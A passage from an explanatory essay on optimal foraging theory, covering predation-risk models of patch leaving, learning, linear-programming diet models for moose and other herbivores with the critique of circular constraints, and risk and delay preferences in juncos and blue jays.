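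Predators also lie in wait in some patches. On arrival, the forager has a 10 percent chance of meeting one, which is always fatal. The longer it survives in a patch, the less likely a predator is to be hiding there, and by the tenth step the risk has fallen below 2 percent. Each journey between patches carries a further 5 percent chance of death. Moving to a new patch and searching it once therefore kills about 14 percent of foragers, so a forager has good reason to keep searching a nearly empty patch that has turned out to be safe.

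Nonacs calculated the best behavior by *dynamic programming*, a method that works backwards from the last time step. For that step, the computer compared staying with leaving for every combination of energy reserves, food left in the patch and current risk, and recorded the better choice and its value. It then used those values to solve the step before, and continued back through 250 steps, by which point the best decisions no longer changed from one step to the next. Nonacs then simulated 20,000 foragers that followed these decisions and compared them with foragers that followed the marginal value theorem. He did this for three measures of success: long-term survival, food delivered to offspring, and matings.

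The state-dependent foragers always did better than those that followed the theorem, and Nonacs reports that they consistently stayed in patches longer than the theorem predicts. The next table gives the success of the theorem's followers as a percentage of the state-dependent foragers' success.

| Simulated conditions | Survival | Food for offspring | Matings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the theorem's own assumptions | 98% | 99% | 91% |
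| Standard conditions, with predators lying in wait | 21% | 78% | 45% |
| The same predators, with all risks ten times lower | 75% | 79% | 97% |
| Constant risk, however long the forager stays | 78% | 96% | 84% |

Where the theorem's assumptions roughly hold, a forager loses almost nothing by following it. But when predators lie in wait, a forager that collects energy at the best possible rate does only about a fifth as well at surviving. So even though staying too long in a patch loses the animal little energy, the length of its stay can still matter a lot for other things, such as survival.

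Accounting for predators with a simple formula helped little. Ecologists had proposed that a forager should minimize the ratio of predation risk to growth, and this rule had accurately predicted where young fish of several species would feed. In Nonacs's standard world, it raised survival from 21 to 32 percent of the best possible.

A more serious problem for the theory is that the simulation sometimes reversed its qualitative predictions. When travel used more energy, foragers maximizing survival or matings left slightly more food behind in rich patches, where the theorem predicts less. Nonacs explains that such foragers may treat the best patches as refuges from predators. The argument for longer stays after longer journeys applies to any rate maximizer, but these foragers were maximizing survival or matings instead.

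Nonacs's model predicts the direction of the errors in his survey, though he already knew that direction when he built it. He also acknowledges that most of the studies don't describe predation risk, reserves and the other factors in enough detail to check whether they account for the results. Of the 19 studies that found overstaying, 15 used captive animals, which presumably faced no predators when they changed patches. If predators explain why these animals stayed too long, the animals must have been following a rule of thumb that works in the wild and still using it in captivity.

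One result that does fit the model rather well is that blue jays that had eaten before the experiment overstayed more than hungry ones. Simulated foragers with large energy reserves also tended to leave less food behind, since they had enough energy to give up some food for safety.

### Bad timing and incomplete knowledge

Imprecision can produce a consistent error. In the square-root patch, a forager that stays 3 minutes too long loses 4 percent of its intake, while one that leaves 3 minutes too early loses 20 percent. Suppose a forager always misses its intended stay by 3 minutes, leaving early as often as late. It should then aim for about 5.7 minutes instead of 4, so it would overstay on average even without predators, because leaving too early loses more food.

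Ignorance is another possible cause, since a newcomer can't know the average for its habitat. In *Resource depletion accelerates rate learning but not composition learning in patch foraging* (July 2026), Kilpatrick and El Hady worked out how an ideal learner would estimate it. Their forager starts with a range of possibilities and updates the probability of each one whenever it finds food or fails to.

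A forager quickly learns how rich a patch was at the start from the gaps between finds, which lengthen as the patch empties. Learning what fraction of patches are rich takes much longer, because each visit adds only one observation, however long it lasts. If 40 percent of patches are rich and the forager always tells rich patches from poor ones, it must visit about 24 patches before the typical error in its estimate of that fraction falls to 10 percentage points.

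How long a forager should stay in a patch to learn about its habitat depends on what it doesn't yet know. If all the patches are identical and it wants to know how rich they are, it should empty each one almost completely. In one simulation, such a forager stayed for about 31 time units, while one maximizing intake stayed for 3.5 when travel was quick and 8.2 when it was slow. But if the forager knows how rich the two kinds of patch are and wants to know how common each is, it should leave rich patches early to visit more patches. Kilpatrick and El Hady cite recent work suggesting that some overstaying is rational learning of this general sort. In the simplest version of this explanation, birds overstay because they underestimate the rest of the habitat. The blue jay results count against that version, since a meal beforehand should not have made the birds' estimates worse. Simulated foragers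 trained by reinforcement learning also overstay, so overstaying doesn't require an evolutionary history with predators.

It is also hard to predict when a forager will leave a patch if different rules earn it the same amount of food. A forager could leave after finding a certain number of items, or after a certain time without finding any. Kilpatrick and El Hady calculated that counting works better when patches are similar and timing works better when they vary, with the switch at a spread of about 24 percent around the mean. At that point, the best versions of the two rules earn the same. But each catch brings a forager that counts closer to leaving, while a forager that times the gaps restarts its wait. Knowing exactly how much food a forager is getting is therefore not enough to predict whether the next catch will make it leave sooner or stay longer.

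### The price of a more realistic model

The marginal value theorem needs two measurements, a gain curve and a travel time. Nonacs writes that an experimenter using a state-dependent model may also have to know what kind of predation the animal faces, what matters to it besides food, how good the overall habitat is, and how much energy it has in reserve.

How a forager should behave depends on the kind of predator as well as the amount of danger. Nonacs gives the hypothetical example of a desert rodent that might meet rattlesnakes or owls. Rattlesnakes lie in wait, so the rodent can reduce the danger by staying longer in a patch that has proved safe. Staying in one patch doesn't protect it from owls, so it does better to forage less and spend more time in its burrow. When Nonacs added a completely safe refuge to his simulation, foragers facing ambush predators spent 0.5 percent of their time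 in it, while those facing a constant risk spent 48 percent. An ecologist who measured the death rate accurately but assumed the wrong type of predator would predict the wrong behavior.

Joel Brown had proposed a simpler correction in 1988. In his model, a forager leaves when its intake falls to the sum of three quantities: the energy it spends on foraging, the energy it would give up to avoid predators, and the energy it would give up to do something else. Kangaroo rats and fox squirrels changed their behavior in the directions Brown predicted. But the second and third quantities are hard to measure before an experiment, so researchers can seldom use the model to make numerical predictions.

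Inferring why a forager behaves as it does is no easier. The theorem predicts that a forager will reduce all its patches to the same density of food. When animals leave more food in rich patches than in poor ones, ecologists have sometimes inferred that the animals are still estimating the quality of the habitat. Nonacs found that the same pattern can appear when the richest patches are also the most dangerous, or when the animal is looking for mates as well as food.

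Apparent successes can be misleading too. Dunning describes bumblebees that start at the lowest flower on a stem, where there is usually the most nectar, and work upward. Researchers cited this as confirmation of an optimality model, until others reversed the pattern so that the top flowers had the most nectar and the bees still started at the bottom.

Nonacs thinks the extra measurements are less daunting than they sound and cites Bernard Roitberg's work on fruit flies, which lay their eggs in fruit. Roitberg's model included the time of day and the number of eggs a fly was carrying, as well as the quality and density of the trees. He compared "optimists," which overestimated how quickly they would find another tree, with "pessimists," which underestimated it. Both did nearly as well as the optimum when their errors were small or moderate, but large errors hurt the pessimists more. Roitberg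 therefore predicted that optimists would be more common in nature, and his observations confirmed it. The prediction was new and depended on a detailed model of one species.

### Giving up on the optimum

In some cases, more measurement would not help. Railsback argued in *Suboptimal foraging theory* (2022) that optimization fails when many different individuals affect one another. How good a patch will be tomorrow depends on which other animals go there, and their choices depend on everyone else's. To calculate an optimal plan, a modeler has to assume that future conditions are fixed and known, which leaves out the competition that ecologists often want to study.

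Railsback advises researchers to "model like engineers instead of mathematicians." The simulated animals in his method still try to maximize their future fitness, but they use crude predictions that the modeler knows are false. Each animal assumes that food and danger will stay at today's levels and that it will remain in whichever patch it picks until a fixed date. It picks the best patch under those assumptions, then chooses again the next day based on its new energy reserves and the new conditions.

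He illustrates this with a ten-day problem that Marc Mangel and Colin Clark had solved exactly in 1986:

| Patch | Daily chance of finding food | Daily chance of surviving predators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 95% |
| 3 | 35% | 85% |
| 4 | 35% | 75% |
| 5 | 50% | 60% |

Railsback's foragers, which used an approximate decision rule, chose patches and survived at rates very close to the exact optimum. Most started in patch 3 and moved to safer patches unless they had been unlucky in finding food. Patch 4 is more dangerous than patch 3 and has no more food. But when Railsback let each catch reduce the next forager's chance of finding food in the same patch by 1 percent, some foragers began to use patch 4, because competition had made patch 3 worse. He did not have to change their decision rule. He could not have predicted this from the exact solution, which applies only when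 foragers don't affect one another's food.

Railsback and colleagues also use the method in trout models that help managers decide how much water to release from dams. Each simulated fish chooses among dozens or hundreds of feeding places as the flow, temperature and competition change from day to day. The models have reproduced many of the ways real trout respond to competitors, warmer water and predators, as well as patterns in whole populations.

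A decision rule that comes close to the optimum in a problem simple enough to solve may still lead to poor decisions in a river, where nobody can calculate the optimum. Railsback therefore tries several rules in the same simulated river and rejects those that fail to reproduce what biologists have observed in real trout. This requires plenty of observations from conditions reasonably like the ones the managers want to know about.

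## The moose diet and the problem of circular constraints

The prey and patch models mostly treat food as a single quantity. A moose in summer needs both energy and sodium, and no one plant is the best source of both. Water plants usually contain more sodium than forest leaves, which is the standard explanation for why moose wade into ponds to feed. But water plants are about 95 percent water, so they take up a lot of room in the stomach.

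In 1978 the ecologist Gary Belovsky built an optimality model of this trade-off for moose on Isle Royale, an island in Lake Superior. Shipley (2010), in *Fifty Years of Food and Foraging in Moose*, counts it among the first and best-known foraging models for plant-eating mammals. Belovsky used *linear programming*, a method for maximizing or minimizing a quantity when every constraint is a limit on a weighted sum.

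### A worked version with two foods

The figures in this version are invented and rounded. Let *L* be the kilograms of leaves a moose eats in a day and *W* the kilograms of water plants, both weighed dry.

| Constraint | Inequality | Invented figures behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding time | *L* + *W* ≤ 5 | A kilogram of either food takes an hour to crop, and the moose has 5 hours |
| Digestive capacity | 4*L* + 16*W* ≤ 32 | A dry kilogram weighs 4 kg fresh as leaves and 16 kg fresh as water plants, and the moose can process 32 kg of fresh food |
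| Sodium need | *W* ≥ 0.5 | Half a kilogram of water plants supplies enough sodium, and leaves supply almost none |
| Energy need | 12*L* + 6*W* ≥ 33 | Leaves give 12 megajoules per kilogram and water plants 6, and the moose needs 33 |

On a graph of *L* against *W*, each inequality appears as a straight line with the permitted diets on one side. The four lines enclose a four-sided feasible set, and each of its corners is a point where two of the lines cross.

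| Constraints that meet at the corner | Leaves | Water plants | Feeding time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium need and energy need | 2.5 kg | 0.5 kg | 3 hours | 33 MJ |
| Sodium need and feeding time | 4.5 kg | 0.5 kg | 5 hours | 57 MJ |
| Feeding time and digestive capacity | 4 kg | 1 kg | 5 hours | 54 MJ |
| Digestive capacity and energy need | 2 kg | 1.5 kg | 3.5 hours | 33 MJ |

The constraints rule out many diets even before we choose a currency. The moose can't live on leaves alone because it would run short of sodium, or on water plants alone because it can process at most 2 kilograms of them, which contain only 12 megajoules. Feeding time and digestion limit what the moose can physically do, but the sodium and energy requirements limit its diet only if we assume it keeps itself healthy, since it could eat only leaves today and fall ill later.

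The constraints still allow infinitely many diets, so choosing one requires a currency, such as energy gained or time spent feeding. All diets with the same energy content lie on a straight line, and higher energy contents give parallel lines farther out. The farthest line that still touches the feasible set meets it at a corner, or along a whole edge if the two are parallel. An energy maximizer should therefore eat 4.5 kilograms of leaves and 0.5 kilograms of water plants. A *time minimizer*, which meets its needs in the least feeding time, should eat only 2.5 kilograms of leaves and the same 0.5 kilograms of water plants.

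A small error in the foods' energy values can change the predicted diet substantially. If a kilogram of water plants held slightly more energy than a kilogram of leaves, the best diet for an energy maximizer would move to the next corner and contain twice as much water plant material.

### What the moose ate

Belovsky and Jordan collected the data for *The Time-Energy Budget of a Moose* (1978) over three summers. They counted torn leaf stalks, fenced moose out of parts of a pond, and crawled through plots counting droppings to estimate the number of moose. Because moose crop water plants with their heads submerged, the researchers imitated the jaws with their hands for as long as a moose stays under.

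In one forest, an average moose ate 3.7 kilograms of leaves, 0.4 of herbs and 0.9 of water plants a day by dry weight. Water plants made up 18 percent of the diet's dry weight but just over half of its fresh weight. In a second forest near the shore, they made up only about 3 percent of the dry weight. Belovsky's model allowed the moose only a narrow range of mixtures, and Shipley reports that within this range the observed diet came closest to the energy-maximizing one.

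It is less clear why moose eat water plants at all. Shipley describes leaves as easier to harvest and digest than water plants, but in Belovsky and Jordan's figures for the first forest, moose cropped water plants faster (20 grams a minute against 17 for leaves), and laboratory tests suggested water plants were also more digestible. So a moose might visit a pond even if it had plenty of sodium. MacCracken, Van Ballenberghe and Peek (1993) raised this alternative in *Use of aquatic plants by moose* for moose in Alaska's Copper River Delta, where plants in small, shallow ponds were an important food.

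The closest agreement came from a later study, Belovsky's *Optimal foraging and community structure* (1986), which applied the method to 14 species on the National Bison Range in Montana, from a grasshopper weighing a fifth of a gram to the bison. Each species could eat grasses and their relatives or broad-leaved plants, within limits set by feeding time, digestive capacity and energy needs. The share of grass predicted for an energy maximizer accounted for 99 percent of the variation in the observed diets, against 50 percent for a time minimizer. None of the 14 energy-maximizing predictions differed significantly from the observed diet, even though Belovsky had chosen a statistical test that made differences easier to detect. This agreement is surprisingly close, given that the marginal value theorem's predictions matched in only 3 of 26 studies.

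### Where the limits came from

In 1993 Norman Owen-Smith, who studied kudu, an African antelope, asked in the title of a paper "how constraining are the assumed constraints?" The worry is that ecologists may estimate an animal's limits from how long it fed or how much it ate, in which case some of the agreement between prediction and observation comes from how they estimated the limits.

Suppose a moose in the worked example eats 3 kilograms of leaves and 1 of water plants, for reasons of its own. An ecologist sees it feed for 4 hours, works out that it ate 28 kilograms of fresh food, and takes both figures for its limits:

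*L* + *W* = 4 and 4*L* + 16*W* = 28.

The only diet that satisfies both equations is 3 kilograms of leaves and 1 kilogram of water plants. If the energy values happen to favor that diet, the prediction will be perfect even though the moose was neither short of time nor full. The same method works for any diet.

Belovsky's method was better than this because he measured the diets separately, by identifying plant fragments in droppings and stomachs under a microscope. But his limits were less independent. For the maximum feeding time, he used the average time he had seen the animals spend feeding, which some of them must have exceeded. For digestive capacity, he multiplied the weight of food in the gut by the number of times a day the gut emptied, but the food was weighed after the animals had eaten as much as they liked. If they stopped before they were full, the result measured their appetite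 rather than their capacity.

Female and non-breeding male pronghorn antelope fed for 218 minutes a day, exactly as the model predicted for an energy maximizer. But Belovsky had also entered 218 minutes as the feeding-time limit, so the agreement is not evidence for the model. Dominant males in the mating season provide a proper test, because the prediction for them doesn't depend on that limit. They fed for only 84 minutes a day because they spent so much time driving other males away from their females. The model predicted 69 minutes for a time minimizer, and the difference was within the margin of error.

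Belovsky's main defense was that heat does limit how long these animals can feed. His separate model calculated the longest possible feeding time from the climate and the animal's physiology. Across seven cases, including moose, its results accounted for 96 percent of the variation in observed feeding times. Belovsky and Jordan had also found that moose fed for about 17 minutes less for each extra degree Celsius. This is the right kind of evidence, because the temperature doesn't depend on what the moose chooses to eat. For most of the Bison Range species, however, Belovsky had not finished the heat calculations. They all fed less on hot days, so he inferred that heat limited them too.

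Feeding less on hot days could also be a preference. Belovsky's 1991 application of the method to caribou, *Insights for caribou/reindeer management using optimal foraging theory*, allows that heat may stop an animal well before it is in danger, at "some set point chosen by the animal." If the animal chooses the set point, it might tolerate more heat when it has a stronger reason to keep eating.

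His second defense was that an animal may still maximize energy in the time it has, even if something other than heat ends the day's feeding. That seems fair, but the model then takes feeding time as given and predicts only which plants the animal eats.

Other evidence suggests that animals stop eating before they have to. Shipley lists winter feeding times of 9.8 hours a day for moose in central Alberta and 4.8 for moose in Denali National Park, though food and weather may explain part of the gap. Biologists in interior Alaska think moose eat less in winter partly because poor food digests slowly and partly because they voluntarily reduce their intake. Belovsky himself cites Trudell and White, who argued that caribou eat a constant amount that just meets their needs and so feed for less time where food is plentiful. Feeding time would then result from the animal's choices, and an ecologist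 who entered it as a constraint would be using the animal's behavior to predict that same behavior.

Circularity doesn't explain everything, though. Cottontail rabbits on the Bison Range fed for 236 minutes a day in both 1978 and 1980, but 1980 was wetter and they could crop grass more than twice as fast. Belovsky's figures, which use the same gut capacity for both years, give a best diet of 38 percent grass in 1978 and 84 percent in 1980. The rabbits actually ate 35 percent and 80 percent. These diets imply that they ate about 670 grams of fresh food a day in 1978 and 660 in 1980. The total barely changed even though the diet changed so much, which suggests that gut capacity did limit how much they ate.

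### A fit that was too close

Huggard (1994), in *A linear programming model of herbivore foraging*, randomly varied the model's measurements for the 14 species within their reported errors and recalculated the diets many times. Only one in 10,000 runs produced a fit as close as the published one.

With Belovsky's measurements, the meadow vole's best diet is 49 percent grass. That rises to 64 percent if its gut capacity is one standard error lower, and falls to 37 percent if it is one standard error higher. An ecologist with measurements like these should expect to predict the wrong diet fairly often, even if the vole maximizes energy perfectly.

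Belovsky replied that reported errors in field data can exaggerate the real uncertainty. In 1986 he had given the example that an animal that takes bigger bites usually takes fewer of them, so errors in the two measurements partly cancel. But Huggard had tried several assumptions about how the errors might be related, and the result hardly changed. Belovsky also argued that surviving repeated tests matters more than precision in any one of them, and by then he could point to 400 published tests in which the predictions agreed very well with observation. Those tests would be strong evidence if their limits were independent of the diets, but they could all share the same flaw if researchers kept estimating the limits from how long the animals fed.

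Later results were more mixed. *Predicting seasonal diet in the yellow-bellied marmot* (1997) reports that the model correctly predicted 8 of 10 marmot diets at two Montana sites between April and June but was less successful in July and August.

### Can an optimality model fail?

The argument about feeding time is part of a wider dispute over whether ecologists can make any optimality model fit the data by revising it. For example, researchers have since proposed a different currency for moose, after captive animals in a winter experiment balanced protein against carbohydrate instead of maximizing energy.

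Pierce and Ollason (1987), in *Eight Reasons Why Optimal Foraging Theory Is a Complete Waste of Time*, argued that the theory is untestable because ecologists can revise their models whenever a prediction fails. Nobody knows in advance what a piece of behavior is for, so a failed prediction may only mean that the ecologist picked the wrong function. It may also mean that the ecologist picked the wrong features of the environment, since ecologists learn which features matter to an animal by watching what it does. Pierce and Ollason compare the resulting models to the old astronomy in which planets circled the earth. Astronomers made that model's predictions accurate by adding smaller circles, called epicycles, even though the planets do not circle the earth.

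Pierce and Ollason give as one example Cowie's correction for the energy his great tits spent. They say that he should then have measured the energy spent travelling and searching experimentally. Instead he accepted the fit and concluded that the birds foraged optimally.

The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith had already conceded part of this in 1978. According to Pierce and Ollason, he accepted that ecologists have to assume that behavior is optimal, but held that they can test only whether it serves a particular function. On this view, a failure of the moose model would count against the claim that moose maximize energy within these particular limits, but not against natural selection. Pierce and Ollason replied that there can then be no evidence for optimal foraging, and that the particular claims are untestable too.

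Pierce and Ollason are right that such tests can't show that animals in general are optimal, but predicting what a moose will eat doesn't require showing that. Their claim that the particular hypotheses are untestable goes too far, because an ecologist can measure how fast a moose crops leaves, or how much its stomach holds, without knowing which diet it will choose. Stephen Stearns and Paul Schmid-Hempel, replying in the same issue of the journal *Oikos*, accused Pierce and Ollason of attacking a straw man and pointed out that every science has circular axioms at its core. They agreed with some of the points near the end of the list, which concern how ecologists carry out and interpret their tests.

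A better answer is an experiment that can rule out a currency. *Is Satisficing an Alternative to Optimal Foraging Theory?* (Nonacs and Dill, 1993) describes one in which ant colonies could forage at a safe site with weak food or a dangerous site with richer food. A colony that maximized energy should always have preferred the rich site, and one that minimized deaths should always have preferred the safe one. A colony that maximized its own growth should have weighed the extra young it could raise on the richer food against the workers it would lose.

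Nonacs and Dill had separately measured how much a colony grew on each strength of food. The difference in energy between the sites did not significantly predict where the ants went, but the difference in growth accounted for 82 percent of the variation. The ants used both sites equally at about the point where the extra growth made up for the deaths. The experiment was therefore able to reject two plausible currencies.

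### Good enough instead of best

Nonacs and Dill were replying to the ecologist Ward, who had proposed in 1992 that animals *satisfice*, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling for an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Ward thought foraging theory lacked alternatives and that satisficing could be one. He cited a study of ground squirrels in which 63 percent of the animals foraged optimally, while the other 37 percent did not and had fewer young.

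Nonacs and Dill asked whether 99 percent would still have counted as satisficing. If "good enough" means surviving and reproducing, every living animal meets the standard, and no observation could refute the claim that animals satisfice. Ward also suggested that an animal short of time or information satisfices by using a rule of thumb. Nonacs and Dill replied that a quick rule may be the best choice for an animal that has to decide quickly: "Constraints do not disprove optimality, they just add new factors into the mix."

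That sentence would not have reassured Pierce and Ollason, since they objected to adding new factors. Nonacs and Dill are right that satisficing is an empty claim until someone says how much is enough, but a researcher can specify that beforehand. Belovsky's time-minimizer model, in which an animal eats a stated minimum and stops, predicted the dominant pronghorns' behavior well. The 69-minute figure is the same whether one calls those males satisficers or optimizers of their free time.

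### Measuring the limit first

A prediction from constraints is testable when the researcher first decides which limits apply and measures them without relying on the behavior being predicted. One healthy moose that regularly cropped food for six hours a day would then refute a five-hour limit. If the ecologist instead raised the limit to six hours to fit that moose, the observation would no longer test the limit.

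Belovsky's own work includes both good and bad examples of how to choose constraints. He left sodium out of the Bison Range model because published measurements suggested that plants there contained about 400 times as much of it as plants in places where sodium seemed to affect what animals ate. That reason didn't depend on what the Bison Range animals ate. He also left out protein, but said that a protein constraint could be added if the model failed without one. Keeping a constraint in reserve this way makes it harder for the test to show that the model is wrong.

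Measuring digestive capacity raised the same problem. N. T. Hobbs argued in 1990 that ecologists should measure it by the dry weight of food, since fiber is what slows digestion. When he did so, the model no longer predicted what mammals ate. Belovsky acknowledged physiological arguments on both sides and favored fresh weight, partly because the model then worked. He also looked for evidence that did not depend on the model, in a very small sample of six published measurements of how much reindeer ate of different foods. The reindeer ate significantly less when the food was wetter, while the effect of fiber was not statistically significant.

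## Birds choosing between risky, delayed and certain food

The prey and patch models assume that a forager maximizes its average rate of intake. That average doesn't show how much the food varies from one meal to the next, or how soon it arrives. Stephens imagines two options that both yield an average of 10 joules a minute, one with a standard deviation of 10 joules and the other with a standard deviation of 1,000. A forager that cared only about the average would not prefer either, but real animals do prefer one option to another when only the variability differs.

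In a 1980 study, Thomas Caraco and colleagues gave yellow-eyed juncos, small seed-eating birds, a choice between a fixed number of seeds and a number that varied unpredictably around the same average. The birds preferred the fixed reward when they were getting enough food to cover the day's needs, and the variable one when they were running short. Some individuals were tested in both conditions and switched their preference. A model of average intake could not have predicted either preference or the switch.

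### When a bird should gamble

A small bird in winter can't feed at night, so by dusk it needs enough energy to last until morning. Suppose it can choose between two feeding places that each yield an average of 10 units of energy by dusk. The yield follows a bell curve in both, with a standard deviation of 1 unit in the steady place and 5 in the variable one.

| Units needed by dusk | Chance of getting enough in the steady place | Chance in the variable place |
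|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 66% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 12 | 2% | 34% |

A bird that needs 12 units will almost certainly starve if it takes the safe option. A bird that needs 8 gains nothing from an unusually good day and could die on an unusually bad one. In general, the chance of success depends on the need minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. A larger standard deviation therefore raises the chance of success when the need is above the average and lowers it when the need is below. This gives the *shortfall rule*, also known as the energy-budget rule, which says that a bird should gamble if it expects to fall short and otherwise take the steadier option.

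The best choice here is the one that gives the bird the highest chance of surviving the night. It depends on the bird's state, so a fat bird and a thin one should choose differently between the same two feeding places.

A second threshold can change the prediction again. Suppose that a bird needs 8 units of food to survive and 12 to survive and breed, and that survival alone is worth 5 offspring in the long run, while survival with breeding is worth 7. A guaranteed 10 units is then worth 5. An even chance of 8 or 12 units is worth 6, because the bird survives either way and breeds half the time. An even chance of 4 or 16 is worth only 3.5, because the bird starves half the time, so the moderate gamble is the best choice. *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023) describes an experiment in which rufous hummingbirds preferred an intermediate amount of variation.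 An ecologist who knew only about the survival threshold would have had no reason to expect this.

### Good results from juncos, poor results since

The follow-up experiment shows how an ecologist can put a bird into energy surplus or deficit. In *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, Caraco (1981) kept four birds of a related species in aviaries at 10 degrees Celsius with ten hours of light. A junco needed 765 millet seeds a day to maintain its weight. It ate about 163 of them in the first hour and a half, which left 602 for the rest of the day.

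Caraco then removed the food for a while before the tests. After one hour without food, a bird that received 120 seeds an hour was on course to get 900 by dark, above the 602 it needed. After four hours without food, a bird that received 60 seeds an hour was on course to get only 270. In each test, the bird first made 24 visits with food at only one feeding station at a time, so that it could learn what each station offered. It then chose freely 25 times.

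Birds with a surplus significantly preferred the constant reward in 26 of 34 tests and the variable one in 2. Birds with a deficit preferred the variable reward in 19 of 20 tests. When supply roughly matched need, birds most commonly showed no clear preference, in 16 of 30 tests.

The direction of the switch was very clear, but gambling may not have saved the birds. The variable reward was never more than twice its average, so a bird on course for 270 seeds could have reached at most 540 by dark, even if it won every gamble. It needed 602 to keep its weight. A bird could lose some weight and still survive the night, so the threshold for survival was presumably lower, but the odds of winning nearly every gamble were tiny. The juncos may have been following a cruder rule than the shortfall rule, such as gambling whenever food comes in slowly.

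Other researchers have often failed to find the switch. Houston and Rosenström report that a 2013 review by Kacelnik and El Mouden found it in only 10 of 35 studies that varied the amount of food. In *Energy budgets and risk-sensitive foraging in starlings*, for example, some birds could eat as much as they normally would and others received so little that they steadily lost weight, but both groups preferred the fixed amount. Houston and Rosenström add that the experimenters in these studies made the predictions themselves and may have left out something that matters to the animal in nature.

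The order of an animal's choices also casts doubt on the shortfall rule. Under the rule, a bird that is short of food and loses a gamble should never switch to the steady option in response, because the loss has put it even further behind. Monkeys and people, however, often switch after a loss and repeat a gamble after a win. Rats are also very likely to repeat a successful gamble.

Some researchers think that preferences about risk are a side effect of how animals remember. In *scalar utility theory*, an animal remembers larger quantities less precisely, and it chooses by comparing one remembered value from each option. Suppose one option always gives a bird 10 seeds, the other gives 2 or 18 with equal probability, and the bird's memory of an amount is typically off by half that amount. The bird remembers the bad outcome fairly accurately, so it nearly always rejects the variable option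 when it recalls that outcome. It remembers the good outcome much less accurately, so it sometimes rejects the variable option even when it recalls the good outcome. It therefore picks the variable option about 42 percent of the time, which looks like caution even though the bird isn't considering its chances of survival. If the numbers are seconds of waiting, where less is better, the same bird picks the variable option about 58 percent of the time.

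Animals do almost always prefer variable delays, so the theory explains something that the shortfall rule doesn't. But it predicts that animals will avoid a variable option that offers two equally likely amounts with the same average as the fixed option. Houston and Rosenström list more than a dozen studies that found the opposite, in animals including pigeons, rats, gorillas and people. The setting can also matter. Rhesus macaques have repeatedly gambled in laboratory tests but avoided risk when they foraged in a large enclosure. Houston and Rosenström conclude that nobody has a simple general account, evolutionary or mechanistic, that fits the evidence.

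### Less food now or more food later

Delay creates a simpler problem for models that assume animals maximize average intake. In experiments, animals often take a smaller, quicker meal even when waiting for a larger one would give them more food per minute. For example, suppose a bird gets an offer every 60 seconds, whatever it chose last time, and can have 2 units of food after 5 seconds or 4 units after 20 seconds. Always taking the larger meal would give it 4 units a minute instead of 2.

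Animals can lose a lot of food by choosing a smaller, earlier reward. *Reassessing intertemporal choice* (Carter, Pedersen and McCullough, 2015) describes an experiment in which pigeons received only about 35 percent of the food they could have had. Across three experiments, including that one, the later reward provided three times as much food as the earlier one, but rats chose it only 20 percent of the time on average and pigeons 3 percent.

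Behavioral ecologists long suspected that the animals were allowing for interruptions, since in the wild a predator or rival may appear before a delayed meal does. But interruptions would have to come about once every 22 seconds to make 2 units of food after 5 seconds as good as 4 units after 20. Pigeons in one experiment behaved as if food lost 75 percent of its value in the first second of delay, which would require more than one interruption a second. Stevens and Stephens (2010), in *The Adaptive Nature of Impulsivity*, accept that interruptions happen but doubt that they are nearly this common. Birds and people also did not become more likely to choose the smaller, sooner reward when experimenters interrupted them.

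A simple rule describes the behavior better. The animal divides the size of each meal by the time between choosing it and getting it, and ignores the rest of the cycle. The quick meal then scores 2/5, or 0.4 units a second, and the large one 4/20, or 0.2. If both meals arrive 30 seconds later, the scores become 2/35 and 4/50, or about 0.06 and 0.08, so the larger meal now has the higher score. Real animals also tend to become more patient when both delays grow by the same amount. A constant risk of interruption can't explain this, because an extra 30 seconds would reduce the value of both meals by the same proportion.

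But why would natural selection leave animals with a rule that costs them so much food?

### The blue jays' shortsighted rule

In 2001 Stephens and D. Anderson suggested that the rule works well in the situations animals usually meet. They gave captive blue jays two tasks with the same payoffs. In the *two-way choice*, a jay waited for a trial to begin, then chose between 2 food pellets after a short delay and 4 pellets after a longer one. In the *patch task*, it waited the same time, hopped to a perch and received 2 pellets after the short delay. It could then stay for 2 more or leave and start again. Leaving gave it the same food in the same time as choosing the small reward in the first task, and staying was equivalent to choosing the large one.

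In the patch task, the jays' choices roughly followed the long-term rate of food intake, and when one option was much better, they strongly preferred it. In the two-way choice, long-term intake influenced them much less, and they took the small reward more often under almost all conditions.

The next table applies the shortsighted rule to some of the delays they used and gives the results in pellets per minute. The first 2 pellets arrive after 5 seconds, and all 4 have arrived after 60.

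| Wait before a trial | Option | Long-term rate | Score in the patch task | Score in the two-way choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 2 pellets | 3.4 | 3.4 | 24 |
| 30 seconds | 4 pellets | 2.7 | 2.2 | 4 |
| 90 seconds | 2 pellets | 1.3 | 1.3 | 24 |
| 90 seconds | 4 pellets | 1.6 | 2.2 | 4 |

With a 90-second wait between trials, the jay does better in the long run by taking 4 pellets. The rule leads it to do so in the patch task, where staying brings 2 more pellets in 55 seconds, while leaving brings 2 pellets only after 95 seconds because the bird must first wait for the next trial. In the two-way choice, the bird has already waited when it chooses, so the rule ignores that time and favors the small reward.

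This agreement in the patch task doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Let *T* be the time from leaving a patch to the first meal in the next one, *t* the extra wait for a second meal, and *B*₁ and *B*₂ the sizes of the two meals. Staying gives the higher long-term rate if

(*B*₁ + *B*₂) / (*T* + *t*) > *B*₁ / *T*.

Multiplying out and cancelling the term *B*₁*T* that appears on both sides leaves

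*B*₂ / *t* > *B*₁ / *T*.

This is the shortsighted comparison between the next meal here and the next meal elsewhere. A jay that follows it in a patch will maximize its long-term intake without considering the long term. Stevens and Stephens argue that selection favored such rules because many natural choices have this structure, while simultaneous, mutually exclusive offers are probably rare. The rule may also be more accurate than a farsighted one, because animals judge short times better than long ones. For example, they can tell 3 seconds from 5 more easily than 11 from 13.

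The jays' later behavior didn't support this explanation in its simple form. In *Choice and context*, Stephens and McLinn (2003) tested whether the same shortsighted rule could account for both kinds of task, and concluded that if jays use a single rule, it is probably a more complex one. In a new version of the patch task, the jays received the 4 pellets first and then chose between staying for 2 more and leaving for the next 4. The amounts and delays at the moment of choice were the same as in the two-way choice, so the rule predicted the same impatience, but the jays were much more patient. A second experiment supported part of the original idea, because the jays seemed to treat travel time and the wait inside a patch as one combined delay.

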